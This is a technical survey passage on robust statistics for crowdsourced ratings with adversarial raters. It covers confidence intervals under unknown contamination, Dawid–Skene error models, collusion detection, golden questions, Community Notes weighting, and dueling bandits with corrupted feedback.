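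The problem is difficult because honest scores can have any distribution. If they follow a bell curve of unknown width σ, the median of n ratings still has an error of order σ(1/√n + ε), where ε is the share of bad ratings. The company can compute the median without knowing σ or ε, but it needs both to say how large the error might be.

### Error bars

A 95% confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that contains θ with a probability of at least 95%. A company that knows ε can get one by adding Luo and Gao's error bound to the median and subtracting it from the median. For 10,000 ratings of which 1% are bad, the interval is 0.12 points wide.

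This doesn't work if ε is unknown, because the length depends on ε. The ladder doesn't help either. It guarantees an error of at most 3f(ε), but as Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025) point out in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, a method can choose a good estimate without measuring how large its error is. The guess that the ladder keeps can't be used as an estimate of ε, because it may be far too low.

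Luo and Gao worked out what is possible if the company knows only that ε is at most 5%. They require an interval that contains θ at least 95% of the time for every ε up to that cap and every strategy of the hostile raters, and ask how short it can be when the actual share is ε:

| | Order of the shortest length | At n = 10,000 and ε = 1%, constants ignored |
|---|---|---|
| ε known | 1/√n + ε | 0.02 |
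| ε unknown | 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) | 0.80 |

The second length shrinks extremely slowly. To halve the term 1/√(log n), a company with 10,000 ratings would need 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, ratings. The term is there even if every rating is honest, because the interval has to allow for possible bad ratings.

The constants matter a great deal, however, and the comparison of 0.02 with 0.80 exaggerates the loss for a cap of 5%. Luo and Gao also give a formula that includes the cap, ε_max:

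1/√n + ε_max/√(log(nε_max² + e)) + ε_max/√(log(ε_max/ε + e))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. For the same 10,000 ratings, the formula gives 0.07. Simply assuming that ε equals the cap gives 1/√n + ε_max, or 0.06. With the published constants, an interval around the median that assumes 5% is 0.33 points long, while the guaranteed length of Luo and Gao's interval is about 2 points. A company that trusts a cap of 5% is therefore better off assuming that ε equals the cap. If the cap is as small as 1/√n, this assumption loses nothing even in theory. The logarithms become important when the cap is high or the number of ratings is very large.

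### Clean data that could be corrupted

Suppose 10,000 honest scores follow a bell curve centred on 7, and the company thinks up to 30% of its ratings could be bad. The same scores could have come from honest raters centred on 6.9 and hostile raters who added the other 30%. The hostile scores would lean slightly upwards, making up the difference between the lower bell curve and the one the company sees.

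Hostile raters can make honest scores centred on 6.9 look like clean scores centred on 7 almost everywhere on the scale. The exception is below about 3.4, where the honest raters, though only 70% of the total, already give more scores than clean data would contain, and hostile raters can't remove them. Only one or two of 10,000 clean scores are that low, so no test can separate the two cases with an advantage of more than about 4 percentage points. An interval that is valid in both cases must therefore contain both 6.9 and 7 at least 86% of the time when the data are clean, so it is usually at least 0.1 long. If the company knew the data were clean, a length of 0.04 would be enough.

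With a million ratings, the interval for data known to be clean shrinks to 0.004, but the shift that hostile raters can hide falls only from 0.1 to about 0.08. It falls so little because the low scores that would reveal it become rarer rapidly away from the centre, which is also where the logarithm comes from.

Luo and Gao's interval uses the same tails. For each of many distances t, it adds t to a low percentile of the scores to get a rough estimate of θ. Hostile raters can lower a low percentile by any amount, but with at most 5% of the scores they can raise it only a little. The estimate therefore can't be far above θ, which gives the company a lower limit for θ. High percentiles give upper limits in the same way. The interval keeps the tightest limit on each side, and how tight these are depends automatically on the number of bad scores.

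How much longer the interval must be when ε is unknown depends on the tails of the honest scores' distribution. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and more extreme scores than a bell curve. If honest scores follow it, a mix of 5% hostile raters and 95% honest raters with a slightly different centre can exactly reproduce clean data. The centre can move by up to 0.05 points, so no interval can be reliably shorter than that, even with unlimited clean ratings. The interval needs less extra length when the tails are lighter than a bell curve's. If the company knows ε, the distribution's shape usually doesn't affect the rate.

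An unknown spread removes the evidence in another way. If honest scores might be spread out slightly less than the data suggest, the absence of extreme scores no longer says anything about their centre. Luo and Gao summarise the possible lengths as follows:

| | ε known | ε unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Spread σ known | σ(1/√n + ε) | σ(1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))) |
| Spread σ unknown | σ(1/√n + ε) | σ |

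Knowing ε to within a factor of two is as good as knowing both ε and σ exactly, but knowing only σ to within a factor of two still leaves us in the bottom right corner. The length also stops shrinking if hostile raters can delete honest scores as well as add their own. If they can alter 5% of the scores this way, they can make honest scores centred on 7 look like clean scores centred about 0.12 points away.

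When more than half of the ratings are bad, a single interval cannot work, but a set of several intervals still can. If at least 1% of the ratings are honest, Luo and Gao can construct a limited number of intervals that together contain θ with high probability. In the earlier example, where five raters say 7 and six say 2, a sensible set has one interval near 7 and another near 2.

### Bad ratings that cancel out

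Not knowing ε does no harm if the bad ratings are spread symmetrically around θ, even very widely, because θ is then the median of the distribution of scores whatever ε is. Xie and colleagues describe a construction from 1945 that gives a range containing θ at least 95% of the time. For 10,000 ratings, the range runs from about the 4,864th to the 5,136th score in order of size, and on clean, bell-shaped data it is about 0.07 points long.

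Raters who want an answer to fail do not err equally in both directions, but comparing answers can make their errors symmetric. Suppose a company wants to know how many points a longer answer gains, and some raters add or subtract arbitrary amounts unrelated to length. Xie and colleagues measure each answer's length relative to the average, so that long and short answers lie symmetrically around zero. They then divide each score by this relative length, which turns the arbitrary amounts into errors that are as often positive as negative.

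The idea extends to several influences at once and gives an interval of order 1/√(n(1 − ε)²), which is the best possible even when ε is known. With enough data, it works even if most ratings are bad. However, it requires the corruption to be unrelated to length, which is a strict condition. If honest raters prefer long answers, a rater who gives every answer a 0 violates this condition by taking more points from long answers than from short ones.

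### Raters who each answer several yes-or-no questions

Many companies ask each rater to mark a series of answers as acceptable or not, and want to know the overall share p of acceptable answers. In *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) study a model that fits this case, in which each of n raters answers m questions. An honest rater says yes to each question independently with probability p, but a share ε of the raters may report any number of yeses.

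Suppose each rater answers one question and 10% of the votes are yes. Perhaps all raters are honest and p is 10%, or perhaps p is zero and all the yes votes are hostile. If both are possible, the interval for p must be at least 0.1 long, however many raters there are. But if every vote is no and most raters are honest, p must be close to zero, and with 10,000 raters an interval from 0 to 0.0015 is enough.

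More questions per rater help because honest raters' totals then form a narrow bell curve, from which a strange total stands out. For p away from 0 and 1, the shortest interval with unknown ε has a length of order

√(p(1 − p)/m) × (1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))) + 1/m

although it never needs to be much longer than p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. For 10,000 raters, p = 0.5 and ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the lengths are:

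| Questions per rater | ε known | ε unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.51 |
| 25 | 0.0024 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 0.05 |

The loss from not knowing ε is still large, but with 100 questions per rater the interval is short enough to be useful. But the model assumes that all honest raters are equally strict. If some say yes to 40% of the answers and others to 60%, their totals no longer form a narrow curve, and a hostile rater's total is harder to distinguish from that of a strict or lenient honest rater.

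Cho and colleagues also show that no such solution exists for a random network in which a bad member can falsify all of its links. The best estimate of how often honest members are linked is about as accurate as in the rating problem, but without knowing ε, no valid interval gets shorter as the share of bad members falls to zero.

### Several criteria and weaker adversaries

Companies often ask for scores on several criteria, such as accuracy, tone and safety. With d criteria, the error bars become a region in d dimensions. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that for n raters and a share ε of bad ratings, the smallest possible diameter of this region is of order √(d/n) + ε if ε is known and 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) if it isn't. With 20 criteria, 10,000 raters and 1% bad ratings, the diameter is 0.05 if ε is known and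 0.87 if it isn't, again ignoring constants.

The region with the smallest diameter is also infeasible to compute in high dimensions, because it combines limits from every possible direction. The researchers show that for a broad class of algorithms, a diameter of 1/√s requires either a number of samples that grows like d to a power proportional to s or an exponential number of steps. They also give an algorithm that roughly matches this limit. Fast algorithms can, however, compute a point estimate with the optimal error without knowing ε.

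All these results allow hostile raters to choose the exact scores that the company sees. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) consider adversaries who can't control the measurement. Their example is an anonymous online survey in which some unsuitable people take part, but trained staff evaluate every response. A bad participant can shift the expected score of a response by any amount, but the measured score still includes random error from the same bell curve as everyone else's. Bad participants therefore can't place their scores precisely enough to make the data look clean.

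For point estimates in this weaker setting, *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) uses Lepski's method to deal with an unknown ε. Intervals still suffer, but less than before. If the size of the measurement error is known, the shortest length for unknown ε is of order

n^(−1/4) + √ε / √(max(1, log(enε²)))

in units of the measurement error's standard deviation. With 10,000 responses and ε = 1%, this gives 0.2, compared with 0.02 for known ε and 0.80 for adversaries who choose the final scores. If the size of the measurement error is also unknown, the length can't shrink faster than n^(−1/8), so ten times the precision requires at least a hundred million times as many responses.

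The company has to decide which kind of adversary it faces before it computes an interval. Wang and colleagues prove that an interval valid against adversaries who choose the final scores can't be as short as one designed for weaker adversaries, even when the actual adversaries are weaker. On most rating projects, suspect raters enter the scores themselves, so the company has to use the longer interval.

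## Raters who each judge many items

A truncated mean treats each item separately and discards the extreme reports, whoever made them. If the same raters judge hundreds of items, a company can also compare their records to learn which raters to trust. This is difficult because the company usually doesn't know which of their labels were correct.

### A table of error rates for each rater

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records even when the true answers are unknown. In their model, every rater has a fixed table with the probability of each report for each true answer. For a yes-or-no question, the table reduces to two numbers, which correspond to a and b in the earlier sections but now differ from rater to rater. The model also assumes that raters err independently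 given the true answer.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with three raters. Suppose the true answer is yes for 20% of all items, and the raters have these tables:

| | Says yes when the answer is yes | Says yes when the answer is no | Report on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | Yes |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | Yes |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | No |

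Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for yes and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for no. The probability of yes is therefore 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three raters said yes. It is this low because yes is rare to begin with and the third rater, who said no, rarely misses a yes.

In practice the tables are unknown too, so the method alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out. The first step computes the probability of each answer for every item from the current tables, as above. The second recomputes the tables from these probabilities:

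share of yes reports when the answer is yes = (sum of P(yes) over the items that the rater marked yes) / (sum of P(yes) over all the rater's items)

The item in the example counts as 0.11 of a yes item and 0.89 of a no item, so it adds 0.89 to the error counts of both rater 1 and rater 2. The two steps repeat until the numbers barely change. Programs often start from the majority vote, and the result can depend on the starting point.

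It may seem circular to grade raters by answers that come from the same raters, but their rates of agreement contain real information. Suppose each rater is equally accurate on yes and no items, and write c for twice a rater's accuracy minus one, so that a coin-tosser has c = 0. If two raters err independently and agree on a share A of their items, then

2A − 1 = c₁c₂

If the first and second raters agree on 74% of a large number of items, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%, the three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The square of the first rater's c is then 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, so c is 0.8 and the rater's accuracy is 90%. The second and third raters have accuracies of 80% and 60%. This doesn't work with only two raters, because one rate of agreement can't determine two accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*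 (2026), which combined labels from two language models, started the estimates from 400 human labels.

The other square root of 0.64 is −0.8, which gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%. A panel of liars fits the data exactly as well as a panel of honest raters, so the company has to assume that its raters are mostly better than chance.

Given that assumption, the model handles simple kinds of bad rater well. If someone says yes to 90% of the items regardless of the answer, the factor for each of their labels (0.9 for yes, 0.1 for no) is the same whether the true answer is yes or no, so it cancels. A rater who always gives the wrong answer is as useful as a perfect one, because the model learns to reverse their labels. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model can't separate truth from lies if too many raters are adversarial. They found no sign of adversarial labelling in any dataset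 they had collected.

### Raters who agree with each other

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the independence of raters' labels given the true answer the model's key assumption. Colluding raters easily violate it. For example, five honest raters might each be independently right 80% of the time, while three colluders toss one coin for each question and all report the result. A majority vote of the honest raters alone would be right on 94% of the questions.

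The model can be fitted to these eight raters in two ways. In the correct fit, the honest raters are 80% accurate and the three colluders are 50% accurate. But three raters guessing independently at random would be unanimous on only a quarter of the questions, and the colluders are unanimous on all of them. In the other fit, the colluders are always right and the honest raters are guessing at random. This fit makes the observed labels about 2.6 times as likely per question, so after a few dozen questions it looks overwhelmingly better. A program that selects it follows the colluders and is right half the time. A plain majority vote of all eight, with ties broken at random, would be right 76% of the time.

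Honest raters can produce the same pattern if several of them consult one chatbot, or if some items are hard for everybody. An extension called GLAD accounts for difficulty by giving each item a number b and each rater an ability s, and the rater is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sb)). GLAD still assumes that raters don't copy each other.

### Finding colluders without known answers

The agreement that causes the model's errors can also reveal the colluders. In the example, 2A − 1 is 0.36 for two honest raters, 0 for an honest rater and a colluder, and 1 for two colluders. A table of these values for every pair of raters therefore splits into two blocks, one of honest raters and one of colluders.

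Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, turn this idea into a method for any number K of possible labels. They start from the rates of agreement between all pairs of raters. If honest raters follow the Dawid–Skene model, each rate between two of them is a product of two lists of K² numbers, one list per rater. The honest raters' columns in the table of agreement rates therefore all lie in a space of at most K² dimensions, and the adversaries' columns generally don't. The method has four steps:

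1. Remove the random noise and the diagonal from the table of agreement rates.
2. Split the raters into two groups, so that the columns in each can be built from one another.
3. Decide which group is honest.
4. Merge the adversaries' labels into those of a single artificial rater, and combine this rater with the honest ones by the Dawid–Skene method.

The third step needs outside information, because the table doesn't show which group is telling the truth. The company must either assume that most raters are honest or know one rater it can trust. With a trusted rater and three labels, the method can in principle handle about 50 adversaries among 60 raters, because it needs only slightly more than K² = 9 honest ones. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) states that collusion is impossible to detect without some true labels. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a trusted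 rater also provides outside information.

In simulations with 60 raters, three labels and 5,000 items, the adversaries agreed on a wrong label for half the items and gave the right one for the rest. As the number of adversaries grew, the accuracy of the ordinary Dawid–Skene method fell quickly to about 50%, while that of the majority vote declined more gradually. The new method stayed more accurate and identified the adversaries almost perfectly. It did less well when the adversaries imitated honest errors on the items they weren't attacking. When 30% of the raters did this and attacked only a few items, the method put all the raters into one group and detected no adversaries.

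The company can use the method without specifying how many adversaries there are. But Traganitis and Giannakis give no guarantee of its accuracy, and they assume that adversaries can't see the honest raters' reports, whereas Guo and Kong assume they can.

A simpler approach scores each rater by how well the other raters' labels predict theirs. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues, 2016) found that raters who answer at random get the worst score. A rater who always gives the wrong label is as predictable as one who is always right, so the score detects random raters but not adversarial ones. Colluders who copy each other would also score well.

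### Questions with known answers

A company can get outside information about every rater by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. Suppose honest raters are wrong 10% of the time and a bad one is wrong 40% of the time. The bad rater gets six questions in a row right with probability 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, so six questions seem to be enough. But an honest rater also makes at least one mistake in six questions 47% of the time. A usable test must allow some mistakes, which takes more questions:

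| Known-answer questions | Mistakes allowed | Bad raters caught | Honest raters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 95% | 47% |
| 10 | 2 | 83% | 7% |
| 20 | 4 | 95% | 4% |

For error rates p (honest) and q (bad), the number of questions needed to keep both kinds of mistake at about 5% is roughly

[1.64 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]²

This gives 19 questions for p = 10% and q = 40%. If honest raters are wrong 20% of the time, it gives 54, and an exact calculation gives about 57. Measuring a rater's accuracy takes longer still. After 80 correct answers out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. (Passonneau and Carpenter print 74% to 86%, which is too narrow.)

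Preference labels are a harder case because, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, they often have no correct answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using a few tens to a hundred test questions that have nearly certain answers and look like all the other questions. For these, they pick the pairs of answers on which a reward model is most confident. On most of six preference datasets, when they took the tenth of pairs on which the model was most confident, it agreed with the human label for more than 90% of them.

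In an experiment with 90 paid raters, they also compared test questions chosen in this way with test questions that contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. Raters who passed the first kind were more accurate on the remaining questions than raters who failed it, and this difference was larger than for the second kind. A careless rater can pass the second kind by noticing the instruction, without thinking about the answers.

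The table above assumes that the test doesn't change how raters behave. But a rater who gets a bonus for passing may put in just enough effort to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that, with n test questions, the uncertainty in who gets the bonus then shrinks only like 1/√(n log n), rather than exponentially as it would if effort were fixed. An adversary who can recognise the test questions is a worse problem, because they can answer those honestly and lie on the rest. If everyone gets the same 20 test questions, raters can identify them by comparing which questions they were given.

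### A few judgments by the organiser

Testing every rater takes a lot of work, and it is impossible without prepared answers. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) show that an organiser can instead personally judge a small number of items after all the ratings are in. Their method works even if most raters are adversarial.

They consider n raters and n items, each with an unknown quality between 0 and 1. At least αn of the raters are reliable, so α is 1 − γ in the notation used so far. The others may collude and know how the reliable raters behave. Each rater scores at most k randomly chosen items, and the organiser judges k₀. The goal is to find the best share β of the items, such as the best tenth. If

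k is at least of order 1/(βα³ε⁴) and k₀ at least of order log(1/(αβε))/(βε²),

the method selects βn items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best ones, with a probability of at least 99%. (Here ε is the permitted loss of quality, not a share of bad ratings.)

Neither number depends on n. An organiser with ten times as many raters and items asks for the same amount of work from each rater and does no more personally. The dependence on α and ε is steep, however. Halving α requires eight times as many ratings from each rater, and halving ε requires 16 times as many. For the better half of the items, so β = 0.5, and ignoring constant factors, the numbers are:

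| Reliable share α | Permitted loss ε | Ratings per rater | Judgments by the organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2,400 | 130 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 20,000 | 160 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 39,000 | 640 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 310,000 | 780 |

Few people would rate 20,000 items, so the result shows what is possible but is not a practical plan for the raters. Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that the true requirement is much lower and suggest a target of log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²), which would be about 230 ratings in the last row. The organiser's share of the work is already close to the minimum, at least when α is no larger than β.

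### Why the organiser can't stay out of it

Suppose 400 of 1,000 raters are reliable. Another 400 shuffle the list of items, all in the same way, and give each item the rating a reliable rater would give the item now in its place. The two groups are the same size, agree among themselves equally well and make the same kinds of error, so the ratings don't show which group is honest. Collecting more ratings doesn't help.

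No rule for a single item can overcome this limit once adversaries are in the majority, but the organiser can overcome it by using their own judgments. At most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the reliable one (two if α is 0.4), so the organiser only has to check which group's favourites are good. If more than half of the raters are reliable, this imitation fails because the reliable group is the largest.

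Finding the groups is the harder part. If each rater scores 100 out of 100,000 items, two raters have only 0.1 items in common on average, so comparing them in pairs is useless. The algorithm therefore works on all the ratings at once:

1. Assign the items at random, and record the ratings in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Missing ratings count as zero.
2. Fill a second table with a list of the best items for every rater. Choose the lists that give the highest total of submitted ratings on the listed items, subject to two limits. No list may contain more than a share β of the items, and the lists may not differ from one another too much.
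3. Score every rater's list by the organiser's judgments, and average the αn lists with the highest scores.
4. Turn this average into a definite set of items by a lottery, in which an item's chance equals its average value. Repeat the lottery if the set does clearly worse than the average on the organiser's judgments.

The second limit in step 2 uses the nuclear norm, a measure that is small when a table's rows are combinations of a few patterns. Reliable raters should all have nearly the same list, so the limit lets their ratings fill in each other's missing ones. It also gives the adversaries their only way to affect the reliable raters' lists, because it applies to all the lists together. The main new step in the proof bounds how much the adversaries can gain from this.

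The limit on the length of a list stops a different attack, in which a spammer gives top marks to a random half of the items to gain more influence than an honest rater who likes only a tenth of them.

The powers of α and ε come from requiring the noise to be small relative to the signal. For m items, the algorithm limits the nuclear norm to (2/(αε))√(αβnm), and random errors can distort the total in step 2 by at most about √k times this limit. The reliable raters submit about αβkn ratings of the best items, and the distortion must be at most a fraction ε of that number. Solving for k gives (m/n)/(βα³ε⁴), which doesn't depend on n when there are as many items as raters.

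The reliable raters can use the scale differently from the organiser, and some can be harsher than others, as long as their average ratings put the items in roughly the same order as the organiser's. If they recognise a good item only 60% of the time, the method still works, but the bound on the loss rises from ε to 6ε. Their errors must be independent, as in the Dawid–Skene model.

### What the organiser has to know

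The method needs α, β and ε in advance. The organiser chooses β and ε, but α is the unknown share of reliable raters. A lower limit is enough, since the guarantee covers any panel with at least αn reliable raters. However, an organiser who assumes 20% when 40% are reliable needs eight times as many ratings from each rater as one who assumes 40%. If the assumed α is too high, the guarantee no longer holds, because step 3 may then have to include adversaries' lists in the average.

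An organiser who can judge items can also check guesses of α, although Steinhardt and colleagues don't discuss this. The organiser could run the algorithm for α = 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and so on, judge a fresh sample from each resulting set, and keep the best set. If one of the guesses is low enough and there are enough ratings for it, the chosen set is nearly as good as the set from that guess. The fresh samples need on the order of 1/ε² judgments per guess, or about 100 for ε = 0.1. Not knowing the corruption level therefore adds little work, because no adversary can influence the organiser's own judgments.

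### Community Notes

On political questions even the organiser's judgments would be disputed. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, asks volunteers to write notes on misleading posts and other volunteers to rate whether the notes are helpful. Its algorithm describes a rating as

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's ideology × note's ideology) + noise

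The ideology term accounts for people who like notes from their own side. A note gets a high quality score only if raters from both sides find it helpful. But after removing ideology, the model gives every rating equal weight, including ratings from people who click at random.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) multiplies each note's quality by the rater's sensitivity, ρ. This measures how closely the rater's past ratings follow the estimated quality of the notes, after adjusting for the rater's generosity and ideology. It starts at 1, the weight everyone has now, and can't fall below 0. The method therefore ignores a consistent liar, whereas the Dawid–Skene method would reverse the lies. The researchers also considered giving more weight to raters whose ratings are easy to predict, but this favoured extreme partisans.

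They fitted the model to 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes by 412,381 raters, from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the current one to reach the same accuracy. They measured accuracy by comparing each model's estimates with its own later ones, which would not reveal a lasting bias.

To test the models against known answers, they simulated ratings with the same pattern of who rated what. A share f of the raters ignored quality. Some of these followed their ideology, some answered at random, and the rest always gave the same answer. The table shows the mean squared error of the quality scores, in units where the true scores have a variance of 1:

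| Bad raters f | Current model | With sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.111 |
| 30% | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| 50% | 0.324 | 0.204 |

The new model is about as accurate with half the raters bad as the current one is with 30% bad, and it doesn't need to know f. However, these bad raters don't coordinate or try to avoid detection.

The researchers also simulated coordinated attacks on the real data. They formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters with established records, and had each group give the lowest rating to the same number of well-rated notes from the other side. The new model reduced the mean squared shift of the attacked scores by 8% for groups of 10, 39% for groups of 40 and 31% for groups of 80. For groups of 80, the typical shift was still about 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 under the current model.

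Goyal and colleagues don't claim that the model is strategyproof. A rater can build up a good record and then use it to attack a few targets. Suppose someone rates 490 notes honestly and reverses their rating on ten others, and all the notes are equally far from average quality. If we ignore the pull towards 1, their ρ is (490 − 10)/500 = 0.96, so they attack the ten notes with almost full weight. A Dawid–Skene table would show only two extra errors per hundred items, and questions with known answers would show none unless they were among the targets. A long record therefore gives little protection against such raters, and the result again depends on how many of them rate the same note.

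## Learning from a stream of comparisons, some of them corrupted

In the cases so far, the choice of items to rate did not depend on earlier ratings. A chatbot company that tests answers on live users can instead use their earlier replies to decide what to show next. It finds good answers faster this way, but a few false replies from adversaries early on can lead it to stop showing its best answer and so stop collecting evidence about it.

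### Regret and the corruption budget

The standard model here is the dueling bandit. "Bandit" is slang for a slot machine, and gamblers learn only about the machines they play. In each of T rounds, a program called the learner shows two options, and a rater names the better one. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a version in which an adversary sees the two options and the honest reply before deciding whether to flip it. The adversary can flip at most C replies over all T rounds, and C is called the corruption budget.

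Every option has a score that the learner doesn't know. Option a beats option b with probability σ(s_a − s_b), where σ can be the logistic function used for reward models. The regret of a round is

2 × (best score) − s_a − s_b

and the cumulative regret is the sum over all rounds. Suppose there are three answers, X, Y and Z, with scores of 1, 0.6 and 0:

| Pair shown | Chance that the first wins | Regret |
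|---|---|---|
| X and X | 50% | 0 |
| X and Y | 60% | 0.4 |
| Y and Y | 50% | 0.8 |
| X and Z | 73% | 1.0 |
| Y and Z | 65% | 1.4 |
| Z and Z | 50% | 2.0 |

A round adds no regret only if it shows the best option twice, but the learner learns nothing from such a round. Weak regret, a more lenient measure, counts no regret for a round if at least one of the two options is the best. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) points out that weak regret can be much easier to keep low, because the learner can keep its current favourite in one position and test challengers in the other.

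A naive learner might compare X and Y 100 times and then show only the winner. X should win about 60 times. If the adversary flips 11 of those wins, X loses 49 to 51 and the learner settles on Y. Over the next 10,000 rounds, the learner loses 8,000 points, more than 700 for each flipped reply.

### Less weight where little is known

A chatbot can give far too many answers to compare them all. Di and colleagues therefore describe each option, together with its context (such as the user's prompt), by d numbers called features. They assume an option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. Each comparison then provides information about other pairs of options that differ in similar ways. Three unrelated answers are a special case with d = 3.

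In each round, their algorithm takes four steps:

1. Estimate the coefficients from the past replies, much as a company fits a reward model, but with a weight on each reply.
2. Compute an uncertainty u for every possible pair. It is large if the two options differ in a way that earlier comparisons have hardly tested.
3. Show the pair with the highest total of the two estimated scores plus a bonus proportional to u.
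4. Give the reply a weight of w = min(1, τ/u), where τ is a fixed threshold.

If φ is the difference between the features of the two options, the uncertainty is

u = √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), with Σ = λI + κ × (sum of wφφᵀ over past rounds)

Here λ is a small starting value, I is the identity matrix, and κ is the lowest slope of σ over the score differences that can occur.

The weight limits how much any single reply can change the estimate. It doesn't depend on who the rater was or which option won, so the algorithm doesn't try to detect lies. Measured in the same units as u, a flipped reply shifts the estimate by at most wu, which is never more than τ, so all C flips together shift it by at most Cτ. Di and colleagues set τ = √d/(C√κ), which makes this bound √(d/κ), about the size of the random error that honest replies cause.

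He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had developed such weights for numerical rewards in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. They explain that without the weights, the limit on the total shift grows in proportion to C, and the regret bound contains a term of order C√T rather than C.

For example, suppose there is one feature, with λ = 1, κ = 0.1 and C = 32, which gives a τ of about 0.1. If the two options differ by 1 in the feature, u starts at 1, so the first reply gets a weight of 0.1. As evidence accumulates, u falls and the weights rise, reaching 1 after about 1,800 comparisons. A learner that gave every reply full weight would have gathered the same evidence after about 1,000. Protection against 32 flips therefore requires about 800 extra comparisons.

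### The cost of corruption when the learner knows C

Di and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order

(d√T + dC)/κ

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term comes from the rounds with full weight and the second from the rounds with reduced weight. Dividing by T gives an average loss per round of order d/√T + dC/T, ignoring κ. If an adversary flips a fixed share γ of all replies, then C = γT and the average loss never falls below the order of dγ. The error of the median, 1/√n + ε, has the same form.

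No learner can improve on this order for every possible σ. For any d, C and κ, and any T no smaller than 4d²/25 or dC, Di and colleagues construct a case in which the regret is of order (d√T + dC)/κ. Their proof treats the two terms separately.

For the first term, each of the d coefficients is either √(d/T)/20 or −√(d/T)/20. T honest replies are too few to determine the signs reliably, so the regret is at least d√T/40.

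For the second, suppose one of ten options has a score of 0.25 and the other nine have 0. The adversary replaces the result with a coin toss the first 1,000 times the learner shows the best option. Comparisons among the other nine are coin tosses anyway, so up to that point the learner sees only coin tosses. With two options per round, at most five options can appear in 1,000 or more of 2,500 rounds. If the best option is one of the others, it is missing from more than 1,500 rounds. Each of these adds 0.5 to the regret, for a total of more than 750. With more options, the adversary can hide the best one for longer.

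Dividing by κ can make these bounds very large. For the logistic function, κ is at most 0.105 if the coefficients' total size B is up to 1, 0.018 if B is 2, and 0.0025 if B is 3. When one option almost always wins, the replies give little information about how much better it is. Di and colleagues give a second algorithm for the logistic function, which estimates the slope for each pair it shows instead of assuming the lowest possible one. This removes κ from the √T term but not from the corruption term, because an adversary can save its flips for lopsided pairs.

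Two results from 2026 extend the case of known C. In *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, Oh (2026) allows replies to arrive late. Regret is then of order d(√T + C + D), where D is the average delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. The algorithm fixes the weight of a reply when it shows the pair, so an adversary can't change the weight by delaying the reply. However, the algorithm needs a budget for both corruption and delay, because its threshold is √d/(C + D). In Oh's simulations, C was 25 and D was 100, so the threshold was a fifth of what corruption alone would have required.

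The other extension, by Di and Gu (2026) in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, covers numerical rewards whose true values may change in every round. Their method also achieves regret of order d√T + dC, but it is too slow to run on large sets of options and again requires knowing C.

### Fixing a tolerance in advance

If the learner doesn't know C, Di and colleagues let it choose a tolerance C̄ before the first round and use that in place of C. As long as C is at most C̄, the regret is at most of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ. If C exceeds C̄, even by one flip, they guarantee only that the regret is at most of order T, which is true of any learner, though the learner may still do better than that.

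For the three answers and T = 1,000,000, the guarantees are as follows, leaving out κ, constants and logarithms:

| Flipped replies | C known | Tolerance 1,000 | Tolerance 10,000 | Tolerance 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 33,000 | 303,000 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 33,000 | 303,000 |
| 10,000 | 33,000 | none | 33,000 | 303,000 |
| 100,000 | 303,000 | none | none | 303,000 |

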